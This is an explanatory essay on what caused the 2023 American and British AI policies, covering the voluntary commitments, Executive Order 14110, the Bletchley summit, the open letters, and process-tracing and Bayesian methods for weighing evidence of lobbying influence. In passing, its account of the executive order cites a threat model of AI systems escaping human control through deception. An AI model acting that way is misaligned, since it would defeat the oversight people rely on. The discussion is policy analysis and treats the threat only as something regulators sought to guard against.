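# Did public alarm or private influence produce the AI policies of 2023?

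## The three policies of 2023 and the rival explanations

Between July and November 2023 the American and British governments produced three policies on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 July the White House announced safety pledges from seven AI companies. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on AI. On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

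All of this happened within a year of the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which brought large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions) to a mass audience. People who took part still disagree about the cause. Some credit the open letters of spring 2023 and the press attention around them. Others credit private briefings and relationships, and still others think ChatGPT would have led to much the same policies by itself.

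### What each policy required

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight pledges under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments, academics and one another. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers inside a trained system that determine its outputs, and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made content, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate change.

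These pledges had no legal force of their own. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to their word. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges could be enforced indirectly, since the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, when the White House described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris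 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), sets out eight principles, including safety, competition, civil rights, workers' interests and the government's own use of AI. Most of the rest assigns work to agencies, much of it due within 90 to 270 days.

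Section 4.2 contained the main new duty for private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The definition's examples are helping non-experts make biological or other mass-casualty weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

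Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, had fast connections, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that capacity would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

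These were duties to disclose. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that had organised the extinction statement, welcomed the order in its *AI Safety Newsletter #25* but observed that companies did not have to adopt sufficient or effective safety practices. A company that found a dangerous ability in its model had to report the test result, but section 4.2 did not forbid it to release the model.

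The Bletchley summit produced no binding rules. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised both short-term and longer-term risks, held the makers of powerful systems responsible for those systems' safety, and promised cooperation. Anthropic (2023), in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct*, drew attention to China's signature. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported for *Time* that the officials present did not try to agree on enforceable rules. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that companies would give governments early access to their models for safety testing, but he did not explain how this went beyond a promise that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made to Britain in June. Two institutional results were more durable. Britain turned its Frontier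 AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of AI risk.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The argument that public alarm produced the policies rests mostly on two public texts from the spring of 2023. The earlier is the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. The letter called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

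The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Later arguments about the letter's effect often rely on this list. Watermarks appeared in the July pledges, and reports on large computing clusters appeared in the October order. Such matches cannot show where officials got the ideas, because several groups can bring the same proposal to the same office.

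According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Other signatories first saw the letter when asked to sign it. The institute said it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale. It also admitted that the letter had leaked on social media before the embargo ended, and that pranksters had added the names of people who never signed.

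The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, of which Elon Musk's drew the most attention. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) also names the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Few people at the leading AI companies signed the letter, which asked those companies to stop their main work.

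The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word extinction statement on 30 May. It reads in part "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no demand for a pause, a regulator or a law. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a *New York Times* report by Roose (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said he wanted the statement short so that experts who disagreed about remedies could still sign.

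More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day it was published. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies first: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again. He was joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared with him the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a serving member of Congress. The center checked signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the trouble with false names.

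### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Publication date on the pause letter |
| 29 March 2023 | The *New York Times* covers the pause letter |
| 1 May 2023 | The *New York Times* reports Hinton's departure from Google |
| 4 May 2023 | The heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI meet senior officials at the White House |
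| 16 May 2023 | Altman asks a Senate subcommittee for regulation of AI |
| Late May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of AI companies in London |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the voluntary commitments |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join them |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit |

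Reliable sources give two dates for the pause letter. The institute's page gives 22 March, as does its director in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by his research institute, Mila, gives 29 March as the day he signed, and the *Times* story has the same date. The institute probably began collecting signatures under embargo a week before the public heard of the letter. The later date is safer for a question about public pressure.

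Sources also conflict over who attended the Washington meeting. Roose writes that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. The official record from the White House (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, but not Hassabis. The official list is the better guide because the July fact sheet names the same four companies. The government attendees included the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the Secretary of Commerce.

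The order of events rules out some explanations. The extinction statement appeared 26 days after the White House meeting, so it cannot have prompted the meeting. When the White House announced the commitments on 21 July, it also said that it was preparing an executive order and that Britain would host a summit. Events after that date can help explain what the order and the Bletchley Declaration contain, but not why the two governments began work on them.

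### Three explanations that overlap

*Public alarm* here means pressure that reaches officials through open letters, press coverage, protest and opinion polls. *Private influence* means pressure or help that reaches them through briefings, drafts, staff placements and personal relationships, whether or not the law counts it as lobbying. The two differ in route, and the same person can use both. Altman gave senators his warning in an open hearing less than two weeks after meeting with White House officials.

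Private influence is also a neutral term, covering both a company executive protecting a business and an unpaid academic explaining a technical point. People can also have access without having influence. Some civil society delegates had seats in the closed sessions at Bletchley, but one of them, Vidushi Marda, told Perrigo that most of the consequential decisions were opaque to them "even though we are in the room".

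The *ChatGPT-alone explanation* differs from the others in being counterfactual. It holds that the new chatbots would have led to much the same policies without any letters or organised private influence. Perrigo's account of the year starts close to this view, saying that ChatGPT's popularity prompted policymakers around the world to consider regulation. But he adds that ChatGPT breathed life into a "formerly-niche school of thought" about existential risk, and someone had already built up that school. Press coverage makes it harder to separate the chatbots' effect from the campaign's, since reporters would have written about alarming chatbots either way. The explanation is right only if the coverage that would have appeared without a campaign was enough to produce much the same policies.

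Public alarm and private influence are hardest to separate in the extinction statement. It was published with a press release and covered around the world, but the signatures came through private contact. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their worries only in private. Two of those leaders, Altman and Amodei, had been at the White House that same month. Executives from five of the seven companies behind the July commitments signed. Meta's leaders did not, and the prominent signatories include nobody from Amazon.

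Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety policy work in 2023, also helped fund the Center for AI Safety, as the center mentioned in its newsletter. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Readers noticed the company names at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. Commenters had a similar argument under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good per unit of effort. One reported that the most common objection elsewhere was regulatory capture, meaning that large firms wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford. Another replied that most signatories were academics with no such interest. The reply answers the charge about motive for most of the signatories, but it does not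 show which names officials paid attention to. A minister may well have cared more about three chief executives than about hundreds of professors.

The dispute matters to people deciding where to give money or what work to do. At Bletchley, protesters from the group Pause AI stood at the front gate with placards while invited experts talked inside, and a person worried about AI could reasonably have chosen either place. If public alarm moved the two governments, placards and open letters deserve more support than they usually get from funders who prefer quiet expertise. If private influence moved them, a would-be campaigner might do more good by learning how a government department drafts a rule. If ChatGPT alone moved them, neither activity made much difference, and it may be more useful to have proposals ready for the next technical shock. It is also possible that officials called in the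 advisers only because the public was alarmed, and that the alarm would have produced nothing usable without the advisers. In that case, a funder who supported only one activity would have lost most of the value of both.

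## How to break the question down and weigh evidence of influence

"What caused the AI policies of 2023?" contains at least four questions. Why did the two governments act on AI? Why did they act in 2023, and not two years earlier or later? Why did they choose these provisions, such as reports on large training runs, over the moratorium or licences that other people wanted? And why did the policies take the form of a pledge, an order and a summit rather than a law? Someone who credits an open letter and someone who credits a private briefing can both be right if they are answering different questions.

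### Four questions with separate answers

Political scientists have long separated the question of why a government acts from the question of what it then does. *Interest groups in multiple streams*, a 2015 article on lobbying, traces the distinction to John Kingdon, who asked why certain subjects reach the agenda and, separately, why certain alternatives get attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe how governments take up very few of the almost unlimited number of problems they could address, and seriously consider very few of the almost unlimited number of possible solutions.

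Kingdon thought that different people dominate the setting of the agenda and the choice of policy alternatives. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of his book, a visible group that includes the president, prominent members of Congress and the media affects the agenda, while a hidden group of academics, career officials and congressional staff affects the alternatives. If 2023 followed that pattern, public alarm would explain why governments acted on AI, and private influence would explain the provisions they chose.

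That is only a reasonable first guess. Kingdon did his interviews in Washington in the 1970s, and the media came up as important in only 26 percent of them. He also found that public opinion mostly limited what officials thought possible and seldom pushed a particular item forward. Hidden specialists also don't always wait for the public to choose the subject. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that an issue can reach the agenda through a crisis or through "policy entrepreneurs", people, including analysts, academics and lobbyists, who look for chances to promote an issue.

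A tax reform in Chile shows how a cause can explain a policy's timing without explaining its content. The reform, which is the main example in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), abolished a tax subsidy that favoured the rich in 2005. The governing centre-left coalition had discussed abolishing the subsidy during several earlier reforms, but dropped the idea each time because the right-wing opposition resisted. During the 2005 presidential campaign, the right's candidate blamed the government for the country's inequality. The president responded by linking the subsidy to inequality and publicly challenging the opposition to help abolish it, and the opposition gave in. This exchange explains why the subsidy ended in 2005, but not where the idea came from, since the government had thought of it years before.

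ChatGPT's release could have played the same role in 2023. If officials or outside experts already had a proposal for reporting rules, the release might explain the policy's date but not its content. Conversely, an adviser may have supplied the wording of a clause without affecting whether an executive order was issued.

Each question also needs a clear alternative to compare with the real outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, borrows the term "contrast space" for the set of alternatives that define what it would mean for something not to have happened. The question of why Biden signed an order changes depending on whether the alternative was to do nothing or to send a bill to Congress. The same care applies to the but-for test, which checks whether the outcome would still have happened if one cause had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. For example,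 without a particular adviser, the order might have lacked one clause but still have been signed.

### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case against evidence on each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. If the pause letter led a government to act, somebody in that government had to hear of the letter, take it seriously and ask for options, and somebody else had to turn the options into a text. A researcher looks for evidence of each step and asks what else could have produced that evidence. Collier recommends starting with a narrative or a timeline, because explaining a change requires first describing the situation before and after it.

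Some evidence bears on a claim much more heavily than other evidence. Researchers still sort evidence into the four categories from Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). Collier adapts these categories from a version by the political scientist Andrew Bennett and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

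A *straw in the wind* is evidence that makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the stable dog did nothing on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests that the dog knew the visitor. A minister's mention of the pause letter in a speech would be about equally weak evidence that the letter influenced the minister, who could have read it after deciding what to do.

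An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to remain possible, but passing does not prove it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the suspect Fitzroy Simpson fails one because only a member of Straker's household could have arranged the curry that hid the opium given to the stable boy. The extinction statement also fails one as an explanation of the White House meeting, because the meeting came first. This rules out only the published statement. Private conversations with the same executives could have come earlier, and a claim about those would need its own test.

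A *smoking gun* strongly supports an explanation, but its absence weakens the explanation only slightly, since most guilty people are not caught holding the weapon. The curry is a smoking gun for the claim that the plot began in Straker's household. For a policy, the equivalent might be an email in which an outside group sends officials the wording of a clause before the officials have drafted anything.

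*Doubly decisive* evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does this in politics, so researchers usually combine several. Holmes rules out Simpson because of the curry, and rules out suicide because Straker could not have struck himself so hard. Several weaker clues then point to the horse, which kicked Straker when he tried to injure it. This method depends on a complete list of possible explanations. A researcher who ruled out the letters and the lobbyists, and concluded that ChatGPT must have caused the policies, might have overlooked plans that officials made for their own reasons.

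The category of a piece of evidence depends on what the researcher already knows. Straker, a horse trainer, was carrying a surgical knife. If a trainer would almost never own one, the knife is a smoking gun for his plan to hurt the horse, but if it is merely a bit odd, it is a straw in the wind. Mahoney's *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012) argues that hoop tests and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind when there is enough doubt about them. If a policy and an earlier paper both call for watermarks, the match is a straw in the wind at most, because many groups wanted them. A match on a peculiar number or definition that had appeared in only one earlier paper would be much better evidence.

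Collier also takes from Mahoney the idea of looking for side effects. Holmes notices that some sheep have gone lame and infers that Straker had been practising on them. The sheep played no part in Straker's death, but their lameness supports the account of what he was planning. If the pause letter frightened ministers, they probably did other things as well, such as asking civil servants for briefings on loss of control over AI. Records of such requests would support the claim that the letter frightened them, even if the briefings had no effect on policy.

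### The same reasoning with numbers

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories, because evidence differs in strength by degree. They use Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability after learning something new. For two rival explanations, H1 and H2, and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

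The prior odds are the odds of H1 against H2 before the researcher considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true, divided by its probability if H2 is true. To estimate it, the researcher imagines a world where H1 is true and asks how surprising the evidence would be there, then does the same for H2.

Suppose H1 is the claim that an outside group drafted a clause, and H2 is the claim that officials drafted it without help. Someone leaks a long exchange of messages about the clause between the group's staff, in which an employee admits to writing the text. If H1 is true, the chance of finding an admission in such an exchange might be 0.8 (the numbers here are purely illustrative). If H2 is true, the chance might be 0.1, because people sometimes exaggerate their own importance to colleagues. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A researcher who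 began with even odds now has odds of 8 to 1 for H1, a probability of about 89 percent. One who began with odds of 1 to 4 for H1 now has odds of 2 to 1, or about 67 percent.

The next example, again with illustrative numbers, uses only a sequence of dates. H1 is the claim that a letter caused a policy, H2 is the claim that it did not, and the evidence is that the letter came first. The probability of that order is perhaps 0.9 under H1, rather than 1, because officials could have seen an advance copy and acted before publication. Under H2 it might still be 0.7, since in a busy year most policies come after some letter. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so even odds become 9 to 7 and the probability of H1 rises from 50 to 56 percent.

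The opposite order would have been stronger evidence. A policy that came before the letter has a probability of 0.1 under H1 and 0.3 under H2, so it would have cut the odds of H1 over H2 to a third. Dates are therefore more useful for ruling out a cause than for establishing one.

Fairfield and Charman prefer to measure the weight of evidence in decibels, defined here as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The leaked admission comes to about 9 decibels and the dates to about 1. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel is about the smallest change in belief that a person can reliably judge. They suggest that evidence strongly decides between two explanations at about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, so the admission would not be enough by itself.

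The weight of a piece of evidence also depends on which rival explanation it is tested against. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman compare the president's public challenge with two other explanations. One is that Chile's party system encourages cooperation between parties. The other is that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, because they owned fewer assets that qualified for the subsidy. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that earlier attempts to end the subsidy had failed. Fairfield and Charman count this as 30 decibels against the party-system explanation, since the same party system had failed to produce agreement several times before. They count it as only 3 decibels, a ratio of about 2 to 1, against the declining-assets explanation, because a slow decline could have ended the resistance in 2005 or in some other year.

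A document can be strong evidence for private influence when the alternative is public alarm, but weak evidence when the alternative is the ChatGPT-alone explanation. Comparing an explanation with "everything else" hides this difference.

The calculation works best when only one of the explanations can be true, but the explanations of the 2023 policies overlap. Fairfield and Charman address this by writing out the mixtures as separate hypotheses, such as "mostly alarm", "both about equally" and "mostly private influence". A mixture can also give each cause a different role, for example that alarm made a government act and private advisers chose the provisions. In 2019 Collier added a note to his article recommending newer work that treats rival explanations as sometimes compatible. If several causes turn out to be real, dividing credit among them is a further problem.

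An analyst can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose an adviser tells a reporter that he drafted a clause, and four other outlets repeat the story. Multiplying the odds by 8 for each of the five reports would turn even odds into more than 32,000 to 1, based on one adviser's claim. Each later report adds evidence only to the extent that, given the earlier ones, it is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

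Critics of the numerical method have a fair case, and Fairfield and Charman concede much of it. Nobody can measure the probability that a lobbyist would boast, and a precise figure can make a guess look more certain than it is. Fairfield and Charman's full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. In a supplement to *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research* (2018), they cite statisticians who advise researchers to report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own prior odds. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, thinks the logic helps even researchers who never use numbers. The numbers are probably most useful in an argument, because two people who disagree about the leaked messages can find out whether they differ over how often lobbyists boast or started with different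 opinions of lobbyists.

### What each explanation should leave behind

It helps to write down the expected evidence before looking for it, because otherwise almost any document can seem to fit the explanation the researcher already favours.

| Explanation | What a researcher should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public alarm | Officials start or speed up work soon after a rise in coverage or public worry. Internal papers cite letters, polls or voters' concerns. Governments under less public pressure do less. | Officials had settled on the policy before the rise. Similar policies appear where the public paid little attention to AI. |
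| Private influence | Briefings or drafts come before the official text. Unusual wording or thresholds appear first in an adviser's paper. Officials change a draft soon after a meeting. | Officials had the same provision in writing before the contact. Many unconnected groups had proposed it. Officials rejected the advisers' most distinctive requests. |
| ChatGPT alone | Officials respond to the product itself before any letter or briefing. Countries with little organised campaigning adopt similar policies. Provisions come from plans that officials already had. | Work stalls until a letter or briefing arrives. Provisions address dangers that few people would infer from using a chatbot, and their wording comes from organised advocates. |
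| Alarm and private influence together | Officials look for advice because the public is worried. Advisers supply proposals that they had made earlier without success. | The advisers had already succeeded before the alarm. Officials had their own reasons to act and their own text. |

Much of the available evidence fits several rows. A president's mention of ChatGPT in a speech is consistent with all four cases. A minister who quotes the pause letter may have read about it in a newspaper or received a copy from an adviser. The most useful evidence shows how a particular official heard of an idea and what they thought before.

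Public pressure and private influence are also hard to separate within a single campaign. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, lists four channels through which interest groups can affect policy. They can lobby officials directly, run public campaigns so that voters put pressure on officials, and help choose who holds office. Business also has "structural power", meaning that governments consider how firms might react even if no firm has asked for anything.

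Structural power matters especially for voluntary pledges, because a company has to agree to them. Officials might have left out a demand they expected the companies to refuse. No meeting or memo would record that influence, and the table's second row would not capture it.

### Sequence and resemblance

The fact that one event followed another does not show that the first caused the second. By the time the White House announced the voluntary commitments in July 2023, the public had seen two famous statements, a Senate hearing and months of stories about chatbots, so timing alone cannot show which of these influenced the commitments. A coming policy can also prompt a public statement, because campaigners often publish when they hear that a government is about to decide something.

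A match between what a group wanted and what it got is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Researchers call such a match "preference attainment", and many use it to measure influence. They place a group's preferred policy and the outcome on the same scale and treat a short distance between the two as a sign of influence. Vannoni writes in *Studying preference attainment using spatial models* that the method has come to dominate the field although researchers have hardly discussed what it can and cannot do.

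The great advantage of this method is that it can cover many groups and proposals at once. The European project INTEREURO, in which Dür took part, compared what more than 1,000 interest groups wanted with the results of 70 legislative proposals from the European Commission. In an interview for scilog's *the single market of interests*, he said that business groups had far less influence than people might assume. Dür also points out that the method can detect secret lobbying, since successful influence should be visible in the outcome however a group exercised it.

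But the method cannot easily distinguish a group that changed the outcome from one that was lucky. A government may adopt a proposal because the public already wanted it, or because a more powerful group asked for the same thing. Groups may also misstate what they want, for instance by demanding more than they expect to get. And a simple count of wins and losses does not reflect how much each issue matters to the group. As Dür explains, a group that wins on 20 percent of the issues looks weak, yet may have won on every issue it cared about. He concludes that the method is likely to overestimate influence.

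The method can also misjudge groups with extreme demands. Suppose a government's policy ends up at 30 on a scale where 0 means no rules for AI and 100 means a complete halt. A company that wanted 30 gets a perfect score, while campaigners who wanted 100 miss by 70. Yet the government might have stopped at 10 without the campaigners, and might have chosen 30 even without the company. In that case the campaigners moved the policy by 20 points and the company had no effect.

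Dür suspects an error of this type in a study of the 1992 climate convention. The study scored each country's influence by how close the result came to the country's position, and it rated the United States as substantially less influential than the European Union and Japan. For the same reason, the pause letter may have had influence even though nobody paused AI training in 2023, and several companies liked the voluntary commitments but did not necessarily design them.

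Researchers can improve the measure by including a "reversion point", the policy that would apply if the decision failed. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that including this point changes estimates of success, though how it is included matters little. For the American policies of 2023, a simple reversion point might be the rules already in force. But the reversion point differs from what the government would have done without a particular group, which is the comparison needed for the but-for test.

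### Influence that leaves few traces

Open letters leave a public record of their text, their signatories and much of the coverage, while a conversation over dinner may leave no record at all. A researcher who counts documents will therefore tend to find more evidence for public alarm, even if private influence was stronger.

Dür thinks that process tracing tends to underestimate the influence of lobbying because researchers who fail to find one step in the chain conclude that it did not happen, when they may only lack a source. A European proposal may also pass through the legislature with hardly any lobbying because interest groups shaped it before the Commission published it. Sometimes groups influence policy without contacting officials at all. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate how farm lobbies would react to any reform.

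Bayes' rule shows how much a search that finds nothing should count against an explanation. Fairfield and Charman discuss an example of Bennett's in which smoking-gun evidence has a 20 percent chance of turning up if an explanation is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. Suppose the explanation starts with a probability of 40 percent. Finding the evidence raises it to about 73 percent. Finding nothing lowers it only to about 36 percent, because the researcher would probably have found nothing either way.

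Missing evidence matters more where influence should have left a record. If officials had to log every meeting with outside groups and the log was complete, an empty log would seriously weaken a claim that such meetings took place. It would be a mistake to treat the missing evidence as a sign of how clever the lobbyists were, because an explanation that fits both a full archive and an empty one is supported by neither. People who believe in private influence should be able to name some record that would exist if they were right, such as a calendar entry, an earlier draft or an invoice.

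Dür recommends combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. Agreement between the two is reassuring, but he admits that there is no obvious way to resolve a disagreement, and that using both takes time a researcher could spend finding better sources for one of them.

### Witnesses with reasons to claim or deny credit

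Much of what people know about private meetings comes from those who attended them. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress members or donors, or play it down so that nobody organises against them. Officials like to appear independent. A group may also inflate its opponents' power to provoke a public backlash. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complained about the other's influence.

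Surveys of supposedly neutral experts measure reputations for influence, so they do not remove the problem. The experts may be repeating a common belief such as "big companies are powerful". That belief deserves some scepticism, because an American project on 98 randomly chosen issues, which Dür cites, found that a group's money only weakly predicted its success.

In Fairfield and Charman's approach to testimony, the evidence is that a particular person made a particular statement, and the researcher asks how likely that statement would be under each explanation. This works better than sorting witnesses into honest and dishonest. They imagine an adviser who says that a president's public appeals persuaded Congress to pass a pension reform. The adviser would have a strong reason to say this whether the appeals worked or the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress.

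The same approach works for claims about AI policy. Suppose a nonprofit tells its donors that it changed a government's mind. As an illustration, the chance that it would say this might be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so hearing the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by only 1.5. Now suppose an official who would rather appear independent says that the nonprofit wrote a clause. Officials rarely volunteer this, so the chance might be 0.2 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false, which multiplies the odds by 10. An official's denial is weak evidence, because officials tend to deny outside influence whether or not it happened.

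Self-interest is a reason to discount a statement, but sometimes only slightly. In the Chilean case, the former president and a finance ministry official both said that the challenge to the opposition had worked, a claim that made their own government look good. Fairfield and Charman still gave the statements a weight of 10 decibels because they trusted the two men's knowledge and sincerity. They treated the statements as one piece of evidence because the two men had probably discussed the reform.

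Honest witnesses make mistakes as well. Dür warns that people forget, read later knowledge back into earlier events and turn unconnected events into a story. Researchers also tend to interview whoever is easiest to reach. For the policies of 2023, those are probably people who still work on AI and have told their version many times. An email that an official wrote in May 2023 is usually better evidence of what the official knew then than an interview given years later. Specific claims are also easier to check than general ones. A researcher can check an adviser's claim to have sent a particular paragraph on a particular day more easily than a claim that "we were very influential".

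## Measuring public alarm: press coverage, opinion polls and the open letters

If public alarm moved the American and British governments in 2023, the public must have been alarmed before those governments acted. The open letters contributed only if they added to the alarm that the chatbots had already caused. Pollsters measured the alarm fairly well, at least in the United States. It is much harder to measure how much of it the letters caused, because several alarming events happened within a few weeks and pollsters rarely asked the same question before and after any of them.

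### Press coverage and searches

News coverage of AI rose sharply when ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a partly automated analysis of articles from sites such as Forbes, Fox News and the Times of India, dates the rise to the end of November 2022 and finds the same pattern in Google searches. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample come from the first six months it covers. After ChatGPT's release, the average article mentioned AI 11.8 times, up from 8.8, so AI was probably the main subject more often.

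Most of this coverage had little to do with catastrophe. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, records a big increase in articles from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased the most and those about long-term risks more modestly, but the majority made no central argument about risk. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) covers 91,930 English-language articles, collected with search terms that ranged from "ChatGPT" to "facial recognition" and "driverless car". It found that 19.1 percent of them mentioned any negative impact.

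Existential risk was a minor theme in coverage of AI's risks. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), 50.9 percent of North American articles on AI's risks dealt with societal risks and 32.9 percent with legal and rights-related ones, but only 6.7 percent dealt with existential risks, compared with 9.0 percent in Europe. If the North American share also held for the larger collection of 91,930 articles, about one AI article in 80 would have concerned existential risk. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples, and neither isolates the weeks around the letters.

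There is less evidence from search data. *How popular is ChatGPT?*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports that Google searches about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had roughly quadrupled in two years. The subject was still about as obscure as colonising the moon, and the graph of searches showed no clear effect from ChatGPT. However, "alignment" is a specialist term, and a worried newspaper reader would be more likely to search for something like "is AI dangerous".

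The most useful count would cover a fixed set of newspapers day by day and include only articles that mention both AI and extinction or loss of control. For the pause letter, a researcher would compare the two weeks after GPT-4's release with the two weeks after 29 March, when the press picked up the letter. For the extinction statement, they would compare the two weeks before 30 May with the two weeks after. No published count appears to do this. Existing studies can show that ChatGPT transformed coverage of AI in general, but not how many articles about danger either letter produced.

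### Two crowded months

GPT-4 came out only 15 days before the *New York Times* covered the pause letter, so monthly figures combine the two events. Even a daily count would not fully separate them, since a story about the letter was also a story about GPT-4, and editors may have run it because readers had just heard of the model.

May was even busier. Hinton's departure, the White House meeting and the Senate hearing all took place in the 30 days before the extinction statement. Reporters treated these events as parts of one story. The Los Angeles Times illustrated its report on the statement with a photograph of Altman at the hearing, and said that experts had come together "again", two months after the pause letter.

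Alarmed coverage had also begun before either letter. Techdirt's *2023*, a critical chronology of what its author considers a panic, traces the snowballing coverage to a *New York Times* story, apparently Roose's February account of an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called the story one of the most-read in the paper's history. By 12 June, *Time* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. The chronology treats both letters as part of this escalation, which is plausible, but it doesn't show how much alarmed coverage there would have been without them.

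*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses a related claim, that talk of extinction drove hype and investment in AI. It proposes a simpler explanation: ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then increased concern about existential risk. Similarly, if ChatGPT caused both the open letters and the public's worry, the two would coincide even if the letters had persuaded nobody.

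### What people told pollsters

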